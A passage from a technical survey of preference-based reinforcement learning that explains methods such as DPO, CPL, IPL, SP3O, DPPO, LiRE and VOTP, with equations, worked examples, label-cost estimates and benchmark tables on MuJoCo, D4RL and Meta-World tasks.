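*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which selects clips that the current policy would be likely to produce, an aim it shares with query-policy alignment. Heo and colleagues argue that selecting clips this way alone makes the teacher's guidance too local, so the reward model overfits to early labels and the critic overestimates values. PoLiCER therefore uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset a reward network and the critic trained on it. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods on walking and robot-arm tasks.

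Resetting a reward network takes computation but no new labels, because the new network can learn from all the labels already collected without having fitted the early ones first. Resetting the critic as well is sensible because its values still reflect old rewards after the buffer has been relabelled. But a new critic guides the policy poorly until it has trained for a while. The drop after PEBBLE's pre-training shows how harmful this can be when labels are wrong, so the timing of resets matters.

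### Where the remaining gap comes from

With enough correct labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, even though PEBBLE used the same policy learner and its reward changed during training. On these tasks, a changing reward is therefore not a serious obstacle once the algorithm relabels its experience. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, frozen rewards were no easier to learn from than changing ones, which also suggests that the changes were not the main problem.

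In STAR's tests with few labels, improving the policy learner raised performance more than improving the reward model. Averaged over the two orders in which the regularisers could be added, the conservative critic accounts for 57% of their joint gain on Cheetah run, 58% on Window Open and 60% on Sweep Into. Some of the critic's error is unrelated to preferences, because it also occurs when the critic is trained on the true reward. On Walker, Liu and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.12 for PEBBLE's critic and 0.07 for the critic of SAC trained on the true reward. On the door task, the figures were 0.52 and 0.45.

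These shares show where a repair helped, but the error may have begun elsewhere. SAC learns well from the true reward without a conservative critic, so the policy learner's weaknesses matter most when the reward is wrong. The conservative critic keeps the policy close to actions it has tried, which also keeps it away from behaviour that the reward model is likely to misjudge. The most plausible explanation is that the reward model causes most of the gap and the policy learner widens it. Better policy learning can then greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it cannot help when the learned reward ranks a bad policy above a good one, as it did for the spinning Reacher arm.

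## Learning a policy from comparisons without a reward model

An error in the reward model spreads to the critic and from there to the policy. A reward model also has its own settings to tune. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, found that policies got worse if the reward model was trained for too few or too many steps, and finding the right number usually takes extra labels. Several methods therefore fit the policy or the critic directly to the comparisons. These methods still have to assume how the teacher's answers relate to good behaviour, and they differ mainly in that assumption.

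### Direct preference optimisation and its conditions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) appeared in 2023 as a way to train language models. The teacher compares two responses, $y^+$ and $y^-$, to the same prompt $x$, and DPO treats each whole response as one decision with a reward $r(x,y)$. The policy should earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly it has to stay close. The best such policy has a known form:

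$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the last term is the same for both responses. It cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one label is

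$$-\log\operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

If $\beta=1$ and the policy is twice as likely as the reference to produce the preferred response and half as likely to produce the rejected one, the predicted probability of the label is 80%.

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and the reward for one action no longer determines how good that action is. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the derivation to sequences. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under the best policy, including the penalty for departing from the reference. If each action leads to exactly one next state, then

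$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Over a segment of $H$ steps, the values in the middle cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_H)$$

For a language model, both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, and both run to the end of the episode, where the remaining value is zero. Short clips of a robot usually start in different states and stop before the episode ends. If one clip starts with the robot on its feet and the other with the robot on its back, the starting values might differ by far more than the rewards earned in either clip, and the DPO loss omits that difference.

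Randomness in the environment causes another error because the equation for a single step contains the expected value of the next state, while the robot reaches one particular state that may be better or worse than expected. These differences do not cancel, so DPO would credit the policy's actions for lucky outcomes. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) therefore limits DPO to single decisions and deterministic dynamics. In MuJoCo, where the state and action determine the next state, the mismatched starting and final states are the bigger obstacle.

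### Replacing reward with advantage

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (CPL) that avoids these conditions by adopting the regret model, in which people judge how close the actions in a clip came to the best possible ones. CPL therefore sums the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$ over a clip instead of the reward. In a deterministic environment without discounting, this sum is minus the clip's regret, so it already includes $V^*(s_0)$ and $V^*(s_H)$, the two values that DPO could not cancel.

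CPL also assumes that the best policy earns a bonus of weight $\alpha$ for varied actions, as in soft actor-critic. The advantage of an action is then proportional to its log-probability:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

$$-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

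The sums run over the preferred and rejected segments. Training is ordinary supervised learning and needs no critic or reward. DPO is the special case where the segments are one step long and start from the same state, with an added term that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Comparisons leave the zero point of a reward model undetermined, but CPL fixes the zero point of the advantages, because raising every advantage by a constant would make the action probabilities sum to more than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited labels if the teacher follows the regret model.

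With limited labels, many policies fit equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, where the teacher has compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy mostly takes the action that the teacher has not judged. They therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum of log-probabilities by a number $\lambda$ below 1, so that raising the probability of both recorded segments lowers the loss. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, the average loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. This keeps the policy near the recorded actions but, like any such penalty, gives no information about whether an untried action would have been better.

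The main experiments used six Meta-World tasks and recordings from policies that succeeded in 16% to 60% of runs. Labels came from a program that estimated regret with the critic of a fully trained expert, so they matched CPL's assumption. With 10,000 comparisons of 64-step segments, CPL had a higher success rate than the competing methods on five of the six tasks. The main competitor learned a reward and then optimised it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard algorithm for recorded data. With camera images instead of direct state readings, CPL performed about as well as the reward-based method on most tasks and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

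CPL did even better when the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments, which produced about 3.1 million labels. Most of these labels can be inferred from the others, but even a teacher who made no mistakes would need about 24,600 answers to rank all the segments, which would take at least 20 hours at three seconds per answer.

Hejna and colleagues also used the human labels from the Preference Transformer study, with 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. The table gives D4RL scores.

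| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

To make learning from so few labels easier, Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, an idea from Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, and then used it to label many more pairs. The network judges whole segments and never scores a single step, so it is not a reward model, but it can misjudge unfamiliar segments as a reward model can. They suspect that CPL did badly on the second dataset because one person had labelled it by fixed rules that did not follow regret. This is plausible, and would mean that CPL's performance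 depends on the kind of teacher.

### Learning through the critic

Inverse preference learning (IPL) keeps the usual assumption that the teacher compares summed rewards, and it keeps the critic. Hejna and Sadigh start from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranged, it gives the reward that a critic implies:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

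If the critic gives an action a value of 50 and the next state a value of 49.5, the implied reward at a discount factor of 0.99 is $50-49.0=1.0$. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the critic until they predict the preference labels. It alternates this step with one in which an ordinary offline algorithm such as IQL updates $V$ and the policy. Segments may start anywhere and the dynamics may be random, because the equation for the implied reward already contains the expectation over next states.

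The labels still do not fix the zero point of the implied reward, so this reward and the critic's values can keep rising from one policy update to the next. IPL therefore penalises the square of the implied reward. Without this penalty, the score on the replay data fell from 73.6 to 10.4 for Hopper and from 59.9 to 4.9 for Walker2d.

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on the human labels for four walking datasets and four robot-arm datasets. The averages below combine D4RL scores and success rates, and every method trained its policy with IQL.

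| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 81.5 |
| Reward model, as Kim and colleagues ran it | 67.6 |
| Reward model, retuned by Hejna and Sadigh | 83.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 |
| IPL | 79.2 |

Tuning the reward model and training it on random sub-clips raised its score by 16 points, far more than any difference between IPL and the other two strong methods. Much of IPL's shortfall against the retuned model comes from one Hopper dataset, where IPL scored 74.5 and the reward model scored 103.0. IPL's results varied less between runs, however, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2.

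Removing the reward network did not clearly reduce the number of labels needed. On five Meta-World tasks with scripted comparisons, IPL succeeded in 40.7% of runs on average with 500 labels, compared with 44.0% for the method with a reward model. With 4,000 labels, IPL succeeded in 62.6% and the reward-model method in 60.3%. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that IPL's implied reward and policy both change throughout training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

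### Why continuous actions cause trouble

DPO and CPL both train on log-probabilities. For a language model, these are the logarithms of probabilities of words from a fixed list. A policy for continuous control usually outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the log-density of an action $a$ is

$$\log\pi(a)=-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

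The gap between a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ therefore changes with the mean at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\big[\log\pi(a^+)-\log\pi(a^-)\big]=\frac{a^+-a^-}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the mean is 0, the preferred action is 0.1 and the rejected one is 0.2. The gradient is −0.4 at a standard deviation of 0.5 and −40 at 0.05, although the actions and the label are the same. Policies tend to become less random as they improve, so the gradient grows just when corrections should be small.

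Widening the gap between the two actions' log-densities also moves the mean below zero, away from both actions, because the log-density falls faster the further an action lies from the mean. The gap changes at the same rate for every value of $\mu$, so the gap alone does not stop the mean at the preferred action.

The loss dampens this when the policy already agrees with the label, but a precise policy is still very sensitive to wrong labels. With $\alpha=1$, the policy at $\sigma=0.05$ predicts the label with 99.8% probability, and the gradient of the loss is only about 0.1. If the teacher picks 0.2 by mistake, the gradient is 39.9, compared with 0.21 at $\sigma=0.5$.

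On Meta-World, Hejna and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the spread. They used the negative squared distance between the action and the mean as the log-probability, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.71. They also report that PPO, one of their comparison methods, needed a standard deviation of at least 0.5, perhaps for a related reason.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, identify the factor $1/\sigma^2$ as the cause of unstable gradients and leave the spread out of the preference loss. In their system, PACT, a person watches a physical robot arm and takes over when it goes wrong. The moment of takeover supplies a comparison without a separate query, since the person's action $a^h$ is presumably better than the policy's action $a^\pi$ in the same state. PACT applies the comparison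 to the policy's mean action $\bar a$, which a squashing function keeps between −1 and 1:

$$\lVert\bar a-a^h\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\lVert\bar a-a^\pi\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The first term pulls the mean towards the person's action, and the second pushes it away from the policy's rejected action. Neither depends on $\sigma$, but the second can still be very steep near the rejected action if the constant $\epsilon$ is small. The second term also makes the mean overshoot the person's action when the correction is small. If the two actions differ by 0.1 in one dimension and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the formula alone is minimized when the mean is about 0.93 beyond the person's action. In PACT the critic also trains the policy and can counteract this.

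PACT uses the takeovers to correct the critic as well. A network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates task progress and finds the stretch before a takeover where progress fell. If the critic values the policy's action above the person's, PACT lowers the critic's targets on that stretch.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL, an earlier system that also learns from human takeovers, on five tasks with a real robot arm. The average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 62.5%.

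These results are strong evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence for the preference loss. On an insertion task, removing that loss lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 80%, while removing the correction to the critic lowered it to 60%. Liu and colleagues did not test a log-probability loss in its place. PACT also receives a reward when the robot completes the task, so it does not learn from preferences alone.

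### Comparing slightly different policies

A method can also avoid log-probabilities by treating the policy as a black box. Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) adds a small random change $v$ to the weights $\theta$ of the policy network. It runs the old and the changed policy and collects $M$ answers from the teacher about which of the two runs is better. If 60% of the answers favour the changed policy's run, the Bradley–Terry model implies that its return was higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. The average of such differences over several pairs of runs estimates how much the change improved the policy. ZPG then moves the weights along $v$ in proportion to the improvement, or in the opposite direction if the policy got worse.

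Random dynamics are no obstacle, because the comparison concerns the returns that the policies actually obtained. Zhang and Ying report that ZPG beat DPO and PPO in environments with random outcomes. They prove that it approaches a policy that no small change to the weights would improve, with an error of order

$$\frac{Hd}{T}+\frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N}$$

where $H$ is the length of a run, $d$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the number of random changes tried per update.

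The bound worsens quickly as $d$ grows. A small network for HalfCheetah, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 5,700 weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the middle term falls to 1 only when $M$ reaches $d^4$, or about $10^{15}$ answers per pair. Although this is a worst-case bound, a large $d$ does make learning harder, because each random change tests only one direction in a space of about 5,700 dimensions, and a typical direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of fastest improvement.

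### Segments with a forecast of the future

The gradient of the policy's own log-probabilities gives all 5,700 directions at once. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use it to learn from short segments without a reward model or a critic. They assume that the teacher judges a segment of $L$ steps by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the teacher's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the current policy continues. The car that speeds towards a wall would thus get a low score even if the clip ends before the crash. Unlike the regret model, this one doesn't require the teacher to know the best possible behaviour. The teacher only has to foresee how the policy on screen will carry on.

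Each round of SP3O has four steps:

1. The current policy, called the reference policy, performs ten runs.
2. The algorithm cuts them into segments and pairs these at random.
3. The teacher answers each query 50 times, and the share of answers for the first segment gives an estimate $D$ of how much better it is, by the same logarithm as in ZPG.
4. The policy trains on these estimates for five passes and becomes the new reference policy.

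As the policy changes during the fourth step, the segments no longer show what it would do. SP3O corrects for this with importance weights, which count a segment more if the new policy is more likely to produce its actions. Before clipping, the loss for one pair is

$$-D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}$$

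where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the latest update. At the start all the ratios are 1, and the gradient makes every action in the first segment more likely if $D$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also uses each pair in reverse order.

A product of many ratios can become extremely large or small, so SP3O also computes the loss with each ratio clipped to the range 0.8 to 1.2, as PPO does. It then keeps the more conservative of the two results. With 20-step segments, the clipped product can still reach $1.2^{40}\approx1{,}500$. The Gaussian problem also remains, but it is milder because newly sampled actions usually lie within about one standard deviation of the mean. The gradient of their log-probability therefore grows like $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$.

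Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the reference and current policies are the same, the gradient from segments points in the same direction as the gradient from whole runs. They also bound the error in estimating the policy's value from segments. If the teacher views $N$ time steps per update and misjudges the future by at most $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

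Longer segments increase the first term, because fewer of them fit in the same viewing time and their average is noisier. They reduce the second term, because the teacher sees more of what happens and has to guess less. With $\gamma=0.99$, $N=90{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\nu=20$, where the largest possible value is 100, the bound is 20.6 for single steps, 16.7 for segments of 50 steps, 11.8 for 200 and 14.4 for 500.

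The experiments used Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer (a jointed chain that moves through fluid), with 100 runs per setting. They compared SP3O at segment lengths of 5, 20 and 50 with ZPG and with two methods that compare whole runs, P3O (from which SP3O derives) and Online DPO (which applies DPO to fresh runs). As the episodes got longer, average reward per step changed as follows.

| Task | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
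|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest episodes, at least one version of SP3O beat every other method on each task. In a further test on HalfCheetah with lengths from 5 to 40, the best length increased with the amount of viewing, as the bound predicts.

The scripted teacher had an easier task than a person would, because for $\hat Q$ it used the rewards that the robot went on to earn after the segment ended. A person who watches 20 steps cannot see the next several hundred. Assmus and colleagues matched the number of steps in the compared clips across methods, but SP3O's teacher also used steps outside those clips. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when a teacher misjudges the future, which is the error that $\nu$ represents. They also included no method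 with a reward model and no agent trained on the true reward, so they give no normalised return.

### The cost in labels

Assmus and colleagues do not state how many answers SP3O needs in total, but the number can be calculated from the published settings. Ten runs make 45 pairs, which contain 90,000 steps when each episode has 1,000 steps. SP3O shows the teacher that many steps in each update. A pair of 20-step segments has 40 steps, so each update uses 2,250 pairs of segments. At 50 answers per pair, that is 112,500 answers per update and 11.25 million over the 100 updates of training. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

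| Method | Pairs per update | Answers over 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG, whole runs | 25 | 125,000 |
| Online DPO and P3O, whole runs | 45 | 225,000 |
| SP3O, 50-step segments | 900 | 4.5 million |
| SP3O, 20-step segments | 2,250 | 11.25 million |
| SP3O, 5-step segments | 9,000 | 45 million |

A person taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer would need 9,400 to 15,600 hours to give SP3O's 11.25 million answers, or roughly five to eight years of full-time work. PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic on a similar running task with 1,400 labels, about 8,000 times fewer. The two tasks have different rewards, and PEBBLE's teacher never erred, while SP3O's answered at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap between the options. These differences make the comparison rough, but neither comes close to explaining a factor of 8,000.

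SP3O needs many labels, largely because it discards its estimates after five passes, and those estimates describe only segments from one version of the policy. A reward model, by contrast, is trained on every label and scores each new step the agent takes. However, SP3O's teacher always judges the current policy, so behaviour like the spinning Reacher arm would get bad labels as soon as it appeared. CPL and IPL can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand stored comparisons, but nobody labels the new behaviour their policies produce.

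Asking once per pair would cut SP3O's total to 225,000 answers. The team did something similar when fine-tuning a language model, setting $D$ to +1 or −1 according to which text was better. They did not try this on the robots, and it would still take about 160 times as many labels as PEBBLE.

Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using an AI model or a fixed rule as the teacher. They also suggest learning a model of the teacher's preferences, but note that it could have the same problems as a reward model. A fixed rule is useful if it can rank clips but not score them. If it scores every step, as the scripted teacher did, ordinary reinforcement learning can use those scores directly.

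## Learning from fixed datasets of behaviour

In offline PbRL, the agent learns from a large set of recorded runs without rewards, often a million steps or more, and a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons of segments cut from those runs. The agent never acts during training, whereas SP3O queries the teacher about new behaviour after every update. Offline training suits robots for which trial and error would be slow or dangerous, and the teacher only has to watch replays.

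Most offline methods first fit a reward model to the labels and use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, then train a policy on the result with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy can produce behaviour that no single recording contains. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) taught a simulated point robot to circle a maze by joining pieces of different trips, although the recordings contained only trips between random places and no complete circuit. Their method also learned from recordings of random actions to keep a pole balanced for an average of 111 out of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings.

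A fixed dataset covers only some behaviour, which limits both reward learning and policy training. The reward model has no preference labels for behaviour missing from the dataset. During policy training, the critic may overestimate the value of an action that nobody recorded. An online agent could try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. Offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, either keeping the policy close to recorded actions or lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. This pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the reward is meaningless, so good results on the standard tests don't necessarily show that the reward model is accurate.

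### Good policies from meaningless rewards

Before testing their method, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in the D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by high returns. The table gives average returns over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
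|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

The reward hardly mattered on the running and hopping data, but it was very important in the mazes, where the recordings show trips to random destinations and imitating them does not lead to the goal.

AWR's objective explains part of this:

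$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, and $V(s)$ is the average return from that state. If every reward is zero, every weight is 1, and AWR becomes behaviour cloning, which imitates the data. A constant positive reward can do better if episodes end when the robot falls. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a run that ends after 50 more steps has a return of about 40, while one that lasts 500 more has a return of about 99. AWR then favours actions that keep the robot upright, although the reward contains no information about falling.

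In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed, using five offline algorithms on dozens of D4RL and Meta-World datasets. Some of these policies beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin, and on Hopper some outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if a state and action lie outside the recordings and 0 otherwise. With $J_{\tilde r}$ and $J_c$ for the expected returns under each, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

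$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0$$

The policy must stay within what the recordings cover for the whole run. Behaviour cloning does not ensure this, because it may copy an action that leads, some steps later, to the point where someone stopped a bad run and the recording ends.

In Li and colleagues' grid-world example, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording stops early if the agent touches lava, and an agent that reaches the key stays there. The longest recordings therefore end at the key, and a pessimistic algorithm learns to reach it under all three wrong rewards. This bias towards behaviour seen in the data can work against the user if the recordings mostly show unwanted behaviour. More varied recordings leave more ways to stay within the data, so the reward has more effect on what the agent learns.

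The effect depends on the algorithm. Luu and colleagues ran the same three tests with IQL, the offline algorithm that Hejna and Sadigh used. The first four rows show D4RL scores, and the last shows the average success rate on four Meta-World tasks.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Zero | Random | Reversed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 33.7 | 28.0 | 48.2 | 0.6 | 87.5 |
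| Hopper, medium-expert | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.8 | 16.8 | 104.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.2 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 0.1 | 72.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.4 | 100.7 | 69.7 | 20.9 | 109.9 |
| Robot arm | 51.9 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 34.2 | 71.0 |

IQL also trains its policy by weighted imitation, so training with zero reward again gives about the same result as behaviour cloning. Random rewards between 0 and 1 did better than zero reward on three of the four walking datasets, probably because positive rewards favour long runs. Reversed rewards gave very poor results on these datasets, so pessimism did not protect IQL from a misleading reward.

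These figures weaken some published comparisons more than others. On Walker2d medium-expert, the reward model, the Preference Transformer and contrastive preference learning scored between 99.9 and 110.2 with human labels, but IQL scored 100.7 with no reward information. Differences between methods on that dataset are therefore weak evidence of how well they learn preferences. On Hopper, the same methods scored well above the results obtained with wrong rewards, so those gains are more credible.

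### DPPO: staying close to the better segment

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* introduced DPPO, which learns from preference labels without assigning a reward to each step. It first trains a transformer to predict which of two segments the teacher prefers. An extra penalty pushes the prediction towards 50% when the segments overlap almost completely, because predictions can otherwise vary widely between nearly identical segments. The transformer then labels pairs from the whole dataset.

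To train the policy, DPPO measures the average distance $d$ between the policy's actions and the recorded actions in each segment. It maximises

$$\log\frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-\lambda d^-}}$$

where $d^+$ is the distance to the preferred segment and $d^-$ the distance to the rejected one. If $\lambda$ were 1, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 would score the same as 1.2 and 1.5, so the policy could drift away from both segments at no cost. With $\lambda=0.5$, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. Contrastive preference learning uses a similar correction. DPPO does not divide its distances by the policy's spread, as a Gaussian log-density does, so its gradients don't explode as the policy becomes more precise.

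With 100 to 500 human labels per dataset, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six walking and running datasets, while the Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 67.8 and IQL with the true reward averaged 82.7. DPPO's margin over the Preference Transformer depends on which study's Preference Transformer results are used. On the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, DPPO averaged 85.0 and the Preference Transformer 70.2 in the DPPO study, but Hejna and colleagues reported 88.1 for the Preference Transformer on the same four.

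DPPO's most striking result was on a task where a robot hand with 24 action dimensions has to reorient a pen. It averaged 75.7 on two datasets, while IQL with the true reward averaged 52.6. The DPPO paper suggests that values are hard to learn with so many action dimensions. But Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, that 60% of the human labels on one dataset and 55% on the other contradict the benchmark's reward. Such labels seem unlikely to teach a policy to score well on that reward. The recordings come from human demonstrations and from a policy that imitates them, so DPPO probably did well largely because it stays close to the data.

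### Making ten labels go further

LiRE (Choi et al., 2024) gets more comparisons from each answer by arranging segments in a ranked list, as IMPEC does with whole runs. Ranking 100 segments by binary search takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairwise comparisons. The list also gives some information about the size of differences, since the difference in reward should be larger between the first and third segments than between the first and second. LiRE replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward sums themselves, so the probability of preferring a segment with a sum of 3 to one with a sum of 2 is 0.60 instead of 0.73.

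LiRE needs queries that share segments. Yang and colleagues tested it on the pen datasets, whose labels compare separate pairs, and attribute its low scores of 4.5 and 14.4 to this requirement. On a button-pressing task with 200 human labels collected for LiRE, it succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for DPPO.

VOTP, a method by Luu and colleagues, starts from ten labels and extends them to unlabelled segments by comparing videos. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each segment into a vector. VOTP then compares the 20 labelled segments with two unlabelled ones, A and B, using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets at the lowest total distance. Every labelled segment carries the same weight, and half of the total weight must go to each unlabelled segment. Most of a labelled segment's weight therefore goes to A if it resembles A more than B.

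The score for A over B adds up, over the labelled pairs,

$$\mu_{+A}\,\mu_{-B}-\mu_{+B}\,\mu_{-A}$$

where $\mu_{+A}$ is the weight that the preferred clip sends to A, $\mu_{-B}$ is the weight that the rejected clip sends to B, and so on. Suppose there is one labelled pair. The preferred clip sends 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B, and the rejected clip sends 0.1 to A and 0.4 to B. The score is $0.16-0.01=0.15$, or 60% of the largest possible value. VOTP keeps a label only if this percentage exceeds a threshold, which the team set between 15% and 45% in simulation. It then trains an ordinary reward model on the ten original labels and the new ones, drawn from 10,000 to 50,000 pairs.

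The new labels agreed with the scripted teacher on 90% to 99% of pairs in six of seven datasets, but on only 67% for Sweep Into. The policy for that task succeeded in 57.6% of runs, close to the 59.0% with scripted labels for every pair. With the reward set to zero, it succeeded in 46.6%, so even a fairly inaccurate reward can be enough on these recordings.

The next table compares the methods with ten labels each, on the same Hopper, Walker2d and robot-arm datasets as before. A scripted teacher provided nearly all the labels. The averages are recalculated from the individual task results because a few of the published averages do not match them.

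| Reward or method | Hopper and Walker2d | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, true reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| IQL, zero reward | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| Inverse preference learning | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 26.8 | 42.4 |
| DPPO | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| SURF | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| LiRE | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6 |

On the robot arm, only LiRE and VOTP did better than IQL with zero reward. An ordinary reward model fitted to ten labels did worse, scoring 31.0, and SURF recovered most of that loss by reaching 49.0. Without the zero-reward row, SURF's 18-point gain would look like evidence that it had learned the task. Ten labels is far fewer than most of these methods were designed for, so the table is a poor guide to how they would rank with hundreds or thousands.

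### Learning what can happen before learning what is wanted

VOTP uses other people's videos to learn which clips are similar. FB-PbRL, which Yang and colleagues introduced, learns something comparable from the unlabelled recordings themselves. It builds on forward–backward representations, an earlier method that prepares an agent for many possible rewards at once. Training has four steps.

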